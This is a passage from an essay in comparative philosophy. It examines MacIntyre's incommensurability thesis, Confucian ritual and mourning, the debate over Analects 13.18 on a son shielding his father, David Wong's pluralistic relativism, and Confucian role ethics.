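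MacIntyre thinks that a description of the virtues neutral between Confucians and Aristotelians would be so bare that it would fit far too many theories. A description detailed enough to be useful will favour one tradition, because every major theory of the virtues comes with its own psychology and its own view of politics and society. For example, both traditions admire people who give to others, but an Aristotelian will explain what makes the giving good in terms of a well-ordered soul and the life of a citizen, and a Confucian in terms of ritual and family. MacIntyre admits that he made his own comparison from an Aristotelian point of view.

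### A gift without a bow

MacIntyre's argument is easiest to follow with *li*, ritual propriety, which has no Greek counterpart. Sim (2007), in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*, explains his position with the example of someone who gives a present but neglects to use both hands and bow. A Confucian may notice a lapse in *li* that keeps the act from being truly generous and the giver from being *ren*. An Aristotelian has no word for *li*, and on Sim's reading MacIntyre thinks an Aristotelian cannot notice the lapse. An Aristotelian, in turn, may notice that an act does not fit the right order of the soul (*psychē*) for a citizen of a city-state (*polis*), but a Confucian has no word for *psychē* or *polis*.

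*Li* covers far more than good manners, including how to approach a prince and which wood to use for an altar. It applies even when a person is alone, and it requires the right state of mind. DeLapp (2024), in *Confucian Rituals and Aristotelian Habits*, distinguishes it from empty ceremony and points out that strict etiquette can be improper, for example when someone is in real grief. The Greek word *ēthos*, custom, is a poor translation because it only describes what people usually do. DeLapp finds a closer analogy in Aristotle's *hexis*, a settled state of character. Both *li* and *hexis* order a person's emotions and make good conduct second nature. But neither word translates the other, because a vice is also a *hexis*, while *li* cannot be vicious.

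Still, "invisible" is too strong, because an Aristotelian who reads a page about *li* can begin to see what is wrong with the gift, and one who lives for years among Confucians will see it at once. MacIntyre says that people can learn a rival tradition's language as a child would, as a "second first language". Silius objects that Sim overlooks this when she attributes to MacIntyre the view that each side must find the other unintelligible. A tradition may also have a concept without having a word for it. The *Analects* has no word equivalent to "justice", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erin Cline finds a concept of justice in its remarks on poverty, the distribution of wealth and fair-mindedness.

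The example conflates two kinds of incommensurability. Traditions are incommensurable in meaning when people cannot state the questions and answers of one in the terms of the other. With incommensurability of evaluation, people may understand each other well but have no shared standard for settling their disputes. MacIntyre's example from physics separates the two. Galileo and the last Aristotelian physicists spoke the same languages, so they had no problem of translation, but MacIntyre still considers their theories incommensurable.

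He applies the point to ethics through "bilinguals", people raised in one community who become members of another, through migration or conquest, and who understand both, including the parts that neither language can express in the other's terms. A bilingual notices the missing bow but also understands why an Aristotelian would call the gift generous. Asked which side is right, the bilingual may be able to say only that the gift seems ungenerous to one community and generous to the other.

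This shows that understanding two traditions is not enough to decide between them, though someone who understands both may still be able to decide. An immigrant's daughter might conclude, for reasons drawn from both of her traditions, that bowing is worth keeping with her grandparents but fussy among colleagues. MacIntyre would reply that her standard is then a third point of view with its own commitments, not a neutral one. That seems right, but it is much less alarming than if she had no reasons at all.

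### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre's discussion of the bilinguals alone would make him hard to tell from a relativist, but he also thinks of a tradition as an inquiry, which can go badly by the standards of the people engaged in it. They may fail for generations to solve a problem they consider central. If they can find an explanation for this failure in a rival tradition, they have a reason to admit the limits of their own and perhaps to change sides. They don't need a neutral standard to reach this conclusion, because they can use their own.

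For MacIntyre, an Aristotelian would have to learn Confucianism from the inside and then write its history from a Confucian point of view, recording where it succeeded and failed by Confucian standards. Only then could the Aristotelian try to explain the failures better than Confucians can. Outsiders may even notice a failure that insiders have never acknowledged. Confucians can do the same with Aristotelianism. MacIntyre also asks each side to present its own position in the way that leaves it most open to defeat.

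This is why MacIntyre is not a simple relativist. He thinks people can discover that their own standpoint is rationally inferior to another. He also holds that Aristotelians who dismiss Confucianism without such an encounter have not yet reached the truth about it, which would make little sense if truth were only what Aristotelian standards support. MacIntyre was also not detached from the traditions he compared. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he had identified as a Thomist, a follower of Aquinas, since 1984.

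His account weakens even the careful version of the objection, that without a neutral standard nobody could have conclusive reason to switch traditions. People whose tradition has failed by its own standards may have very good reason to switch.

It also resolves a question raised by the philosopher Jiyuan Yu, who asks why two systems should still count as incommensurable once their members understand each other. Silius answers that MacIntyre defines incommensurability as a relation that holds "over a certain period of time". Like being married, incommensurability doesn't come in degrees, but it can change from one year to the next. A simpler answer is that Yu's question is about meaning, while the incommensurability that remains is about evaluation.

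The more serious difficulty is that the procedure cannot settle a dispute when both traditions are doing well by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's contrast between modern science and many older world pictures, including Confucian and Daoist ones. The older pictures connect understanding the world with "attunement" to it, which means seeing its goodness and one's place in it. Modern science aims at prediction and control. It has given us a better understanding of physical nature, but if attunement is an ideal, we have failed miserably at it. Neither side has obviously failed at its own aim, so neither has to concede. Disputes about virtue are often similar, since a family that bows properly and looks after its elders is not in crisis by its own standards.

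Love of All Wisdom, a philosophy blog, also questions whether traditions are unified enough to win or lose as wholes. It gives the example of early Mendelian geneticists, who opposed Darwin's theory. Biologists later combined Mendel's and Darwin's theories, and the result explained more than either had alone. Confucians and Aristotelians might likewise resolve some of their differences by merging parts of their views. Thomas Aquinas combined Aristotle's ideas with those of the New Testament, so MacIntyre, a Thomist, has little reason to rule this out.

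### Does understanding require agreement?

Some philosophers argue that traditions must already agree about much, or nobody could interpret them. The argument comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson held that what a belief is about depends on its place in a pattern of other beliefs. If an interpreter attributes to the Confucians a pattern of beliefs about generosity that hardly overlaps with ours, the interpreter loses the grounds for thinking those beliefs are about generosity. David Cooper applied this to morality in 1978, arguing that we can recognise other people's beliefs as moral only if they concern such things as welfare, suffering and the good life, and only if we share many of them. Michele Moody-Adams later concluded that fundamental moral disagreement is impossible.

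The principle is a good reply to anyone who thinks Confucian ethics is incomprehensible to outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several weaknesses in using it to prove moral agreement. We can understand the appeal of a belief without sharing it. We can also share a value but give it a very different weight, as most readers do with Cengzi's care for the body his parents gave him. And it is unclear how much agreement interpretation needs, because we often decide that other people mean the same thing as us but are wrong about it.

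Davidson later wrote that interpreters should "optimize" agreement rather than maximise it. This means finding the right sort of agreement, given what we know about how people make mistakes and how their societies shape them. But interpreters then need other grounds for judging which sort is right. Henry Richardson asks whether it is more charitable to read Machiavelli's *The Prince* as agreeing with us or as a deliberate provocation, and the principle of charity doesn't answer that question.

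DeLapp makes a related argument against the strongest version of MacIntyre's thesis. Any evidence that two thinkers are incommensurable must come from comparing them, and comparing them presupposes that they are commensurable. Like the principle of charity, this argument works only against incommensurability of meaning. MacIntyre already grants that the two sides are discussing the same subject, which is about all that either argument can establish.

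### Shared categories and a shared question

Sim replies to MacIntyre with Aristotle's ten categories, the most general kinds of thing we can say about something, such as what it is, what it is like, how large it is, and where and when it exists. She argues that Confucius uses all of them without having a theory of them. Van Norden (2008) explains in *Sim, May, Remastering Morals with Aristotle and Confucius*, a review of her book, that the most controversial category is substance. Confucius would reject Aristotle's full view of substances as independent and fundamental, but he needs a minimal version because relationships hold between particular people, such as a mother and her child. Otherwise a Confucian could not judge that a certain man is a bad father or that a certain vessel is wrong for the ceremony.

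Sim is probably right about this, but the result is weak, because two people can agree that a gift has a giver, a recipient, a time and a manner, and still disagree about whether the manner was wrong.

Sim's bolder proposal, which would supply a standard, is that Confucians would benefit from something like Aristotle's metaphysics. Aristotle supports his view of the human goal with metaphysics, while Confucius supports his with tradition. Sim thinks metaphysics allows Aristotle to criticise his own society and to justify his views to outsiders. Van Norden doubts the proposal because philosophers have not reached a consensus on metaphysics even within the West. He would begin a conversation between cultures with assumptions as minimal as possible. But MacIntyre's original dilemma applies here too, because minimal assumptions may be too thin to decide anything.

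Yu (2007), in *The Ethics of Confucius and Aristotle*, looks for common ground in the question each thinker asks. Aristotle asks what *eudaimonia* is and Confucius asks where the *dao* is, and Yu argues that the two words correspond because each refers to the highest human good. Greek philosophers agreed that everyone aims at *eudaimonia* but disagreed about what it consisted in. The Chinese schools after Confucius likewise all looked for the *dao* but disagreed about where it led. The sinologist A. C. Graham called the Chinese thinkers "disputers of the Dao", and Yu suggests calling the Greeks "disputers of *eudaimonia*".

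The parallel is helpful because it shows how two traditions can share a question even though people disagree about the answer, both within each tradition and between them. But the questions are not quite the same. Plato's Socrates thought it stupid to ask why anyone wants to be happy, since happiness explains why we want anything else. Confucius said that a man who dies on the day he is told about the *dao* has not lived in vain. This suggests that the *dao* is worth finding even for someone who will have no time to flourish by following it. Unlike Aristotle, Confucius also believed that Heaven had given him the task of restoring a way that the early Zhou dynasty had followed and later generations had lost.

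In *A Review of Jiyuan Yu's The Ethics of Confucius and Aristotle*, Gier contrasts Confucius, who bases moral training on children's love for their parents, with Aristotle, who bases it on human reason. To compare the two fairly, Yu appeals to basic needs, feelings and relationships that all human beings share, an idea he takes from Nussbaum. Xiao (2011), in *Holding an Aristotelian Mirror to Confucian Ethics?*, objects that Yu does not address the debate between Nussbaum and Williams about such appeals. Xiao also doubts Yu's assumption that the *Analects* has a single moral vision. Many people contributed to the text, and an Aristotelian structure may fit some passages well and others badly.

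### Agreement on structure

In *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, Slingerland (2001) makes the most detailed case that the two traditions share a structure. He concedes to MacIntyre that comparing lists of virtues is a mistake, because the lists differ too much. He then takes a description of how virtue ethics works, mostly from MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, and looks for each part in the *Analects*.

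| Feature | Aristotelian tradition | *Analects* |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | People acquire virtues in shared activities with their own standards of excellence | Ritual, music and study of the classics |
| Habit | Training shapes feelings as well as actions until virtue is second nature | At seventy, Confucius could follow his heart's desire without doing wrong |
| Role | People learn virtue as members of a family and a community | Being a good son and younger brother is the root of *ren* |
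| Exemplar | The person of practical wisdom shows what is right where rules give out | The gentleman (*junzi*), and Confucius himself |
| Goal for a whole life | *Eudaimonia* | Becoming fully *ren* |

The parallels extend to details. MacIntyre's chess-playing child has no reason not to cheat while candy is the only reward. Confucius similarly complained that it was hard to find anyone who would study for three years without the prospect of an official salary. When his student Zigong wanted to save money by ending the monthly sacrifice of a sheep, Confucius replied that Zigong regretted the loss of the sheep, while he himself regretted the loss of the rite. In MacIntyre's terms, Zigong and the students who wanted a salary were both concerned with goods external to the practice.

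Neither tradition reduces virtue to following rules. Confucius asked what use it was for a man to know three hundred of the classic *Odes* by heart if he could not act on his own initiative when sent abroad as a diplomat. Book 10 of the *Analects* describes Confucius's clothes, posture and bows in detail, and Slingerland reads it as a portrait of someone adapting ritual gracefully to each situation rather than as a rulebook. Both traditions also allow for reform from within. *Junzi* originally meant a man of noble birth, but Confucius used it for any man of real worth.

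This is good evidence that the traditions share more than a subject. It also makes comparison useful, because Aristotelians and Confucians can ask each other which practices train character best, how to tell real virtue from a counterfeit, and what to do when students care only about the salary. An Aristotelian could learn a good deal from the Confucian use of ritual and music to educate the emotions. Connolly adds that differences such as the Confucian emphasis on filial piety allow followers of the two traditions to challenge and enrich each other's thinking. MacIntyre's own procedure needs something like this shared structure, because the structure lets an outsider see when a tradition has stopped producing the kind of people its followers admire. Confucius thought this had happened in his own time, when people performed the rites without the feelings that belonged to them.

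But the structure leaves open which virtues people should have. A warrior brotherhood or a crime family might also have demanding practices, long training, fixed roles, revered elders and a goal for a whole life. So we cannot use the structure to distinguish a good list of virtues from a bad one, let alone to choose between Aristotle's list and the Confucian one. Slingerland may also have found an Aristotelian structure in the *Analects* partly because he started with an Aristotelian checklist. A Confucian who started with ritual, music and devotion to parents might conclude that Aristotle's ethics lacked several essential parts.

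### Three years of mourning

Besides his argument from structure, Slingerland thinks that both sides have some access to a world of bodies and things outside their theories, which can help settle particular disagreements. The best test in the *Analects* is passage 17.21, which concerns the custom of mourning a parent for three years. Zai Wo, a student, complains that this is too great a burden and proposes one year. Confucius tells him to do that if he would feel comfortable with it. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says bitterly that Zai Wo lacks *ren*. He explains that the mourning lasts three years because a child depends completely on its parents for that long, and he asks whether Zai Wo received three years of love from his own parents.

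The argument starts from the fact that infants everywhere are helpless and need someone to look after them for years, which an Aristotelian can check. It also needs the claim that people owe gratitude for such care. Aristotle could accept this too, since he thought children can never fully repay their parents. So far, the argument could persuade people unfamiliar with *li*.

The remaining steps of the argument are harder to accept outside the Confucian tradition. People might show gratitude by looking after their parents in old age or by raising their own children well, and it isn't clear why they must show it by mourning, or why the mourning should last as long as the dependence did. The figure of three years is also partly conventional, since a four-year-old cannot survive alone either. If a nurse did most of the feeding and carrying, the argument seems to give her a claim to the mourning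 that Confucian custom reserves for parents. To infer three years of mourning from a child's early dependence, one must already believe that ritual should mirror what it commemorates.

Confucius may not have expected the argument to convince a sceptic. When Zai Wo says that three years of mourning is too long, Confucius judges that he lacks the feelings the argument appeals to, and gives it only to the students who remain after Zai Wo has left. Aristotle similarly thought that young people with little experience of life get little from lectures on ethics. The two agree on who is in a position to appreciate a moral argument, but their agreement doesn't help to settle a dispute in which each side suspects that the other was badly brought up.

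The passage is also unusual. Slingerland notes that it is rather late and that the *Analects* seldom connects ritual with human nature. Confucius more often appeals to the will of Heaven. Mencius developed the connection into a theory of human nature that, like Aristotle's biology, gave human life a goal. Virtue ethicists no longer accept Aristotle's biology, so by MacIntyre's test the Aristotelian tradition has a serious problem here. Confucians who rely on Heaven or on Mencius's theory may have much the same problem, and are not well placed to take advantage of the Aristotelians' difficulty.

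### Is Confucian life a live option?

Even an outsider persuaded by Confucius may not be able to live as a Confucian. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), distinguished real from notional confrontations between ways of life. A confrontation is real if some people could adopt either way of life in their actual circumstances, without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. It is notional if people know about another way of life but could not adopt it. For example, nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai.

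Williams thought relativism was true only of notional confrontations, a view he called the relativism of distance. We can call the samurai's life good or bad, but the judgment makes little difference because we do not have to choose between that life and our own. Relativism does not help people in a real confrontation, where they must choose. Williams also thought that confrontations between living cultures are now real, since these cultures are in constant contact.

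Nobody today can live as Confucius did, serving at the court of a Zhou feudal lord. 3:16 AM's *Why I Think A Confucian And Aristotelian Turn Is Impossible* goes further and argues that it is strictly impossible to have *ren* or Aristotle's practical wisdom in their original sense today, because both virtues depended on social relations that no longer exist. However, this argument depends largely on the phrase "in their original sense". If every change in circumstances destroyed a virtue, we could not have even our great-grandparents' virtues. Confucius did not think this, since he accepted silk caps and widened the meaning of "gentleman".

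A revised Confucian life looks much more accessible. It would include devotion to parents, care over everyday ritual, and friends who help one another become better people. Outsiders can marry into families that live this way or move to places where many people do. MacIntyre's bilinguals show that a person can understand a second tradition from within. Belief in Heaven might be an obstacle for an atheist, but Slingerland notes that Xunzi had already given the rites a thoroughly naturalistic basis.

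For many people, then, the confrontation between Confucian and Aristotelian ethics is real, and the relativism of distance is no reason to leave either tradition unexamined. It is less clear whether outsiders can adopt only part of Confucian ethics. A convert might find three years of mourning excessive and settle on one, but Zai Wo proposed the same change, and Confucius thought he had missed the point of mourning.

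## Loyalty to a father against the law, and Wong's relativism

Three years of mourning mainly burdens the mourner, but in *Analects* 13.18 a son's devotion to his father harms a stranger. The governor of She tells Confucius about a local man, Upright Gong, who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that upright people in his village behave differently. Fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and he finds uprightness in that.

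The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Confucius does not say whether a son should cover for his father no matter how serious the crime, or whether the family should compensate the owner. The meaning of the passage is also uncertain. *Yin*, the verb usually translated "conceal" or "cover up", may mean only that father and son keep quiet. Some commentators think the father merely kept a lost sheep without looking for its owner. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, prefers the translation "not disclose", and thinks Confucius would have said the same about a deliberate theft.

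Mencius considered a much worse crime. In *Mencius* 7A35, someone asks him what the legendary sage-king Shun would have done if his father, Gusou, had killed a man. Mencius says that the judge should arrest Gusou and that Shun could not interfere, because the judge would be acting on the law. Shun would then give up the throne as if it were a worn-out sandal, secretly carry his father off to the seacoast, and live there happily for the rest of his life. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Shun honours both of the conflicting values at different moments, respecting the law while he is king and honouring his father after he gives up the throne. Nobody could have deduced this answer from a principle. Later readers have to judge which new cases are enough like Shun's.

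Huang retells a story from an old Chinese history about Shi She, a minister who had to make a similar choice. Shi She chased a murderer, discovered that the man was his father, let him go and put himself in jail. The king offered to pardon him, but Shi She replied that a loyal minister must accept the penalty, and killed himself. He did not think that being a good son excused him from the law.

Plato's *Euthyphro* is the usual Greek comparison. Euthyphro is on his way to prosecute his father for murder. A hired man had killed a slave, and the father tied the man up and left him in a ditch to die. Euthyphro insists that it makes no difference whether a killer is a relative. Socrates, looking for a theory, asks him what piety is, refutes each of his answers, and never says whether the prosecution is right. Confucius does give a practical answer, but he leaves later commentators to supply the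 reasons.

People in both ancient Greece and China recognised duties to the law and to family, but disagreed about which came first. Euthyphro's relatives are outraged and think it impious for a son to prosecute his father, while the governor of She is proud of Gong. The two cases therefore don't show a simple split between Greek loyalty to the law and Chinese loyalty to family.

### Liu, Guo and the owner of the sheep

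Chinese philosophers have argued about these passages since the early 2000s, when Liu Qingping called them a source of corruption in Chinese society, past and present. He also objected to *Mencius* 5A3, in which Shun gives his worthless brother Xiang a territory to rule. Guo Qiyong replied in defence of the Confucians. Deng Xiaomang, a prominent Kant scholar, later sided with Liu, and experts on recently excavated texts then proposed new readings of 13.18.

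Liu's main complaint is that Confucians forget the victims. In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?* (2009), he notes that one defender, Bryan Van Norden, assumes the sheep belonged to a very rich landowner. Nothing in the text supports this, and the sheep may have been all a poor family owned. Liu also asks Confucians whether they would still defend Shun if Gusou had maliciously killed their own innocent parent.

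Liu does not object to partiality as such. He thinks that if his mother and a stranger were both drowning and he could save only one, he could rightly save his mother, but not by trampling the stranger down. His highest principle is "harm no one and benefit human beings", and family love must not violate it. He argues partly from within the Confucian tradition, since Mencius praised sages who would not have killed one innocent person to gain an empire. According to Liu, Confucius and Mencius keep to this principle almost everywhere except where it conflicts with family love.

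Guo (2009) argues in *More Than For The Sake of Defense* that love of other people grows in practice from love of family, so it makes little sense to set one against the other. He blames corruption on unchecked power and argues that family loyalty has historically restrained the state. The Legalists, ancient rivals of the Confucians, relied on strict laws and punishments and regarded family love as a threat to order. At its extreme, their approach led to punishing criminals' relatives and calling on family members to turn against each other. Confucians opposed this by defending the right of relatives to conceal each other's wrongdoing.

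The argument about informers defends the son in 13.18 well, since he has no power over anyone, but it helps much less with Shun, who rules the state. Guo accepts that this difference makes the sheep case easier to defend. Liu points out that powerful officials are best able to hide their relatives' crimes, and imagines one who embezzles public money, resigns and moves to America with his family. He suspects that most Chinese officials would find Shun's example congenial. The metaphor of the root doesn't settle the matter either, since critics answer that a diseased root needs treatment, both for its own sake and for the branches.

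Sarkissian, in *Do filial values corrupt?*, observes that Liu's central claim is empirical, so better readings of the classics cannot refute it. He surveys the evidence and finds no stable or direct relationship between filial values and corruption, and other features of a culture predict corruption better. This weakens Liu's claim about Chinese society but does not answer Liu's moral complaint, because the sheep's owner has still suffered a loss whether or not such cases make a country corrupt.

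Huang argues that the son's silence also serves justice. In his view, an upright person in the Confucian sense makes other people upright too. *Analects* 4.18 tells children to remonstrate gently with parents who do wrong, and to persist even if it wears them out. A father whose son has denounced him is unlikely to listen. The authorities can punish him, but Confucius thought that punishment deters people without making them ashamed. By keeping quiet, the son preserves the relationship in which he may persuade his father to return the sheep and become a better man. The authorities should still look for the thief.

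This reading is attractive, but Confucius doesn't mention remonstration in 13.18, and the sheep's owner has to wait while the son tries to persuade his father. Huang also says that a filial son would do nothing to obstruct justice, but Shun seems to do so when he runs away with his father, who is wanted for murder.

The two sides are closer in practice than their tone suggests. Two of Liu's opponents, Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, proposed that parents whose child has shoplifted should go back to the shop with the child. Liu fully agrees, and adds that these parents are not concealing anything. He would also let Shun visit Gusou in prison. Their remaining disagreement is about the case in which the father refuses to return the sheep.

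### What present-day law asks of a child

Guo appeals to modern law, which he says does not oblige family members to testify against each other. This is too general, because legal systems differ. A 2012 amendment to China's Criminal Procedure Law stopped courts from forcing a defendant's spouse, parents or children to appear as witnesses at trial, but kept everyone's general duty to give evidence. German law lets children refuse to testify against their parents altogether. Federal courts in the United States let spouses refuse to testify against each other, but have generally declined to extend this right to parents and children, so they could compel a son in Gong's position to testify against his father.

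These differences do not divide China from the West, since a German son has more protection on this point than an American one. None of these laws fully adopts Confucius's view, because a son who wants to testify may do so. The usual reason for the exemption is that the law should not demand what most people can't bring themselves to do. The legal historian Fan Zhongxin defends 13.18 in much the same way. Huang replies that if testifying were merely too much to ask, Gong would deserve extra praise for doing it, and Confucius plainly does not praise him.

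### Wong's argument

David Wong thinks that in many moral disagreements between traditions, as in this one, the two sides share their basic values but rank them differently. A reader who believes that children should honour their parents and that thieves should be held accountable can still disagree with Confucius about the sheep. Differences in ranking are easy to miss if we compare only lists of virtues, because loyalty and justice may appear on both lists.

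Wong calls his theory pluralistic relativism, and the version in his book *Natural Moralities* (2006) is the basis for the "bounded plurality" he defended in 2023. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. In many serious disagreements, people accept the same basic values, give them different priorities, and can see that the other side is reasonable.
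2. Morality has functions. It enables people to cooperate, and it helps individuals to flourish.
3. Facts about human nature and circumstances limit which moralities can perform these functions well.
4. Within these limits, more than one ranking of values will do.
5. The best explanation of the disagreements in step 1 is therefore that there are several true moralities, and not one or none.

Step 1 describes what Wong calls moral ambivalence. People experience it when they disagree with someone about an important moral question, understand why a reasonable person could hold the other view, and become less confident that their own view is uniquely right. Wong thinks this is common. His main examples contrast traditions that prioritize community with those that prioritize individual rights.

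Steps 2 and 3 depend on psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology. Human beings have physical and social needs, and their motives range from selfish to altruistic. Wong argues that because self-interest is so strong, every adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, the return of good for good. People also need what he calls effective agency, the ability to set clear priorities among their aims and act on them. They develop this ability largely through the people who raise them. An adequate morality must therefore support close relationships, such as those in the family, and limit the demand for impartiality to make room for them.

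These limits exclude the extreme rankings on both sides of the sheep case. A code that required children to inform on their parents whenever an official asked would damage the relationships that make people capable of living by any code. At the other extreme, Liu mentions a traditional exemplar of filial piety who tried to bury his own son for his mother's sake. No morality that endorsed this could be said to help human beings flourish. Covering for a father who stole a sheep and testifying against him both fall between these extremes.

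According to Wong, whether a person's moral statements are true depends on the norms their group accepts, as long as those norms respect the universal limits. "A son should stay silent" can therefore be true when a Confucian says it, and "a son should testify" can be true when a member of another society says it. This is a restrained form of metaethical relativism, since a whole society can be wrong.

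Step 1 is the weakest part of the argument. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that many people feel ambivalent. People often grant that an opponent is reasonable without becoming less sure of their own position, and those who do lose confidence may do so because they already find relativism plausible. Liu's reply in the Chinese debate supports this doubt. He ends by asking whether we should violate other people's basic rights to benefit our relatives, and answers simply "no". But the argument does not need step 1. If human nature limits the acceptable moralities without narrowing them to one, pluralistic relativism is a serious possibility, however confident people feel.

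### Living with people who rank differently

Wong does not conclude that we should leave other societies alone. He also thinks people can accept his theory and keep their own morality. If that morality meets the universal limits, its values are real, and nobody can live by every adequate morality at once. A Confucian can still think that a son should protect his father while admitting that a decent society might expect otherwise.

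Wong thinks every adequate morality must include a value he calls accommodation, the aim of living peacefully with people who hold rival moral views. He thinks people should also, where possible, learn from their rivals, compromise with them, and handle disagreements in ways that preserve the relationship. A law that excuses children from the witness box but leaves the police free to investigate is a fair example of such a compromise, whether or not its drafters intended it as one. Wong later applied his relativism to two much harder cases, abortion and female genital cutting, where any compromise leaves at least one side believing it has allowed a grave wrong.

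### Is practical wisdom enough?

A universalist can accept nearly all of this and still reply, as Nussbaum does with her example of the navigator, that practical wisdom adjusts to circumstances within a single true morality. Aristotle observed that a meal too small for Milo, the champion wrestler, would be too large for a beginner. Confucius told one student to consult his father and elder brother before acting on what he had learned, and told another to act at once, because the first was too bold and the second too timid.

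The Chinese philosopher Lao Siguang interprets 13.18 in this spirit. Treating workers fairly when they move stones means asking the strong to move more than the weak. In the same way, an upright person treats a father who steals differently from a stranger who steals, because the relationships are different. Huang thinks this is right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why one should stay silent about the father and expose the stranger, rather than the reverse.

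Wong replies to the universalist that general principles and local circumstances are not enough to produce a definite morality. A group also needs what he calls local criteria, which express its own priorities among values. Holding the circumstances fixed tests this claim. Practical wisdom can explain why the governor and Confucius would each judge the case differently if the sheep's owner were rich, but not why they still disagree when both are discussing the same sheep, the same poor owner and the same stubborn father.

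There may be less disagreement here than Wong needs. If Huang is right, Confucius and the governor have the same idea of uprightness and disagree about which action expresses it better. Part of that dispute is about whether a father improves more after a quiet talk at home or after a trial, and a universalist could settle that part by investigating the facts. Shun's case is better evidence for a difference in ranking, because Mencius does not suggest that carrying Gusou to the seacoast would reform him or help the victim's family.

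A universalist can also accept both rankings as reasonable without becoming a relativist. *Moral Ambivalence, Relativism, and Pluralism* (2016) defends this position. It argues that ambivalence is the thought that two incompatible actions can both be permissible from a single point of view. On this account, Wong is really an objectivist pluralist.

If pluralism is right that silence and testimony are both permissible, then both men exaggerate, since the governor should not hold up Gong as the standard and Confucius should not correct him. On Wong's theory, each can truly say that a son ought to do what his own society expects. Pluralism seems to describe the case of the stolen sheep better, at least where the harm is small and the family can repay it. It also allows for a single virtue ethics that people everywhere could adopt, in which loyalty and justice are both virtues and some conflicts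 between them have more than one good answer. But Confucius did not think silence was just one good option among several, and a Confucian who adopted this ethics would have to give up that part of 13.18.

### Are the limits too loose, or too local?

Liu would object instead that Wong's limits permit too much. A society can be stable and cooperative while its rulers find posts for their brothers and shield their fathers from prosecution. Wong judges a morality by whether it helps human beings flourish on the whole, and does not claim that it must do so for every individual. That standard may leave out the people harmed by other families' loyalty, such as Xiang's subjects or the children of the man Gusou killed. Wong could reply that a morality must give these people, too, some reason to cooperate, and that his norm of reciprocity protects them. It probably protects them from the worst treatment,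 but it is less clear whether it would secure redress for lesser wrongs, such as the theft of a sheep.

It is also unclear whose ranking counts. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a few Confucian families in the mostly individualistic United States. Their values look mistaken by the standards of American society but are correct by those of the Confucian tradition, to which they also belong. The disagreement between Liu and Guo raises the same problem within China. They quote the same books but rank family and justice differently, so no single Chinese ranking makes one of them right. If Wong lets each person's mixture of loyalties decide, moral truth will begin to vary from individual to individual, which he wants to avoid. If he lets the majority decide, dissenters are wrong merely because they are outnumbered. He would also have to exclude rankings that people accept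 only under coercion, and the reviewer finds his account of this incomplete.

Other critics suspect that some of the limits are local values presented as universal ones. Wong bases his norm of reciprocity on the assumption that self-interest is a permanent part of human nature. Mahāyāna Buddhists hold that everyone can overcome self-interest and become a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. They base this on meditation, which they believe reveals that we are not really separate selves. Wong can point out that even Buddhist societies have norms of reciprocity, and that a morality has to work for people who are still far from enlightenment. This defends the norm, but it does not show that psychology and biology should be the final authority on what human beings can become.

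Machuca (2009), in a review titled *Natural Moralities*, similarly questions whether accommodation belongs to the universal limits or only to the local criteria of Wong's own group. If it is local, a society could reject it and still have a true morality. Wong includes it among the universal limits because people who disagree have to live together, both within a society and between societies, so a morality without it would fail to secure cooperation. This argument is convincing for neighbours who need each other, but it gives a powerful state much less reason to accommodate a weak one whose cooperation it can do without. The charge of injustice against spreading one list of virtues is most serious in that situation.

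## Whether Confucian and Buddhist ethics are virtue ethics at all

Some scholars think that calling Confucius or the Buddha a virtue ethicist wrongs their traditions by describing them in terms that do not fit, even if nobody asks their followers to change anything. "Virtue ethics" is a modern Western category. Rosemont and Ames (2016), in *Confucian Role Ethics*, complain that the comparisons are one-sided, because scholars keep finding something "missing" in Confucius, such as Aristotle's highest form of happiness, but hardly anyone writes that the sage is missing in Aristotle.

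The label "virtue ethics" can also be so loose that it commits nobody to any particular view. Love of All Wisdom's *On the very idea of Buddhist ethics* (2016) observes that it is a residual category for traditions that are neither consequentialist nor deontological. Buddhism may well be virtue ethics in this sense, but that tells us very little about what Buddhists share with Aristotle.

Cokelet (2016), in *Confucianism, Buddhism, and Virtue Ethics*, proposes a stricter test, which classifies an ethics by which facts about value it treats as basic and how it explains good motivation in terms of them. He points out that a list of virtues is not enough to make an ethics a virtue ethics, because Kant also wrote at length about virtue, and a utilitarian can recommend kindness on the grounds that kind people do more good. Practical advice is not enough either, because people can agree on it for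 different reasons. Two people may both admire someone who obeys God's commands, one because she thinks the commands are binding in themselves and the other because she thinks obedient people make the world happier.

| Theory | What is basically good | What makes a person well motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism (the version based on welfare) | Only the welfare of living beings | Motives that promote welfare, directly or indirectly |
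| Kant | Welfare, and a will that respects the moral law | Respect for the law, which any mature person can achieve by willing it |
| Aristotle | Welfare, and what is noble in character and action | Trained feelings and judgement, without which people cannot fully see what is noble |

Cokelet admits that his reading of Aristotle is contentious, and some scholars think that Aristotle based even nobility on welfare. The table still shows what someone would have to establish about *ren* or Buddhist compassion before calling it a virtue in Aristotle's sense.

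### Roles before character

Rosemont and Ames think Confucian ethics fits none of these rows. In their view, a person is the sum of the roles he or she lives, such as this woman's son, that man's neighbour and those students' teacher. Without these roles, nobody would be left to have a character. They call this view role ethics.

On this view, virtue happens between people. Rosemont and Ames translate *ren* as "consummate conduct" and compare it to a string quartet, where each musician plays distinctively but the beauty comes from how they play together. They also turn nouns into verbs, such as "virtuing" and "son-ing". People learn how to behave from the roles themselves. A woman becomes good by living as a good daughter and then extending what she has learned to the wider community.

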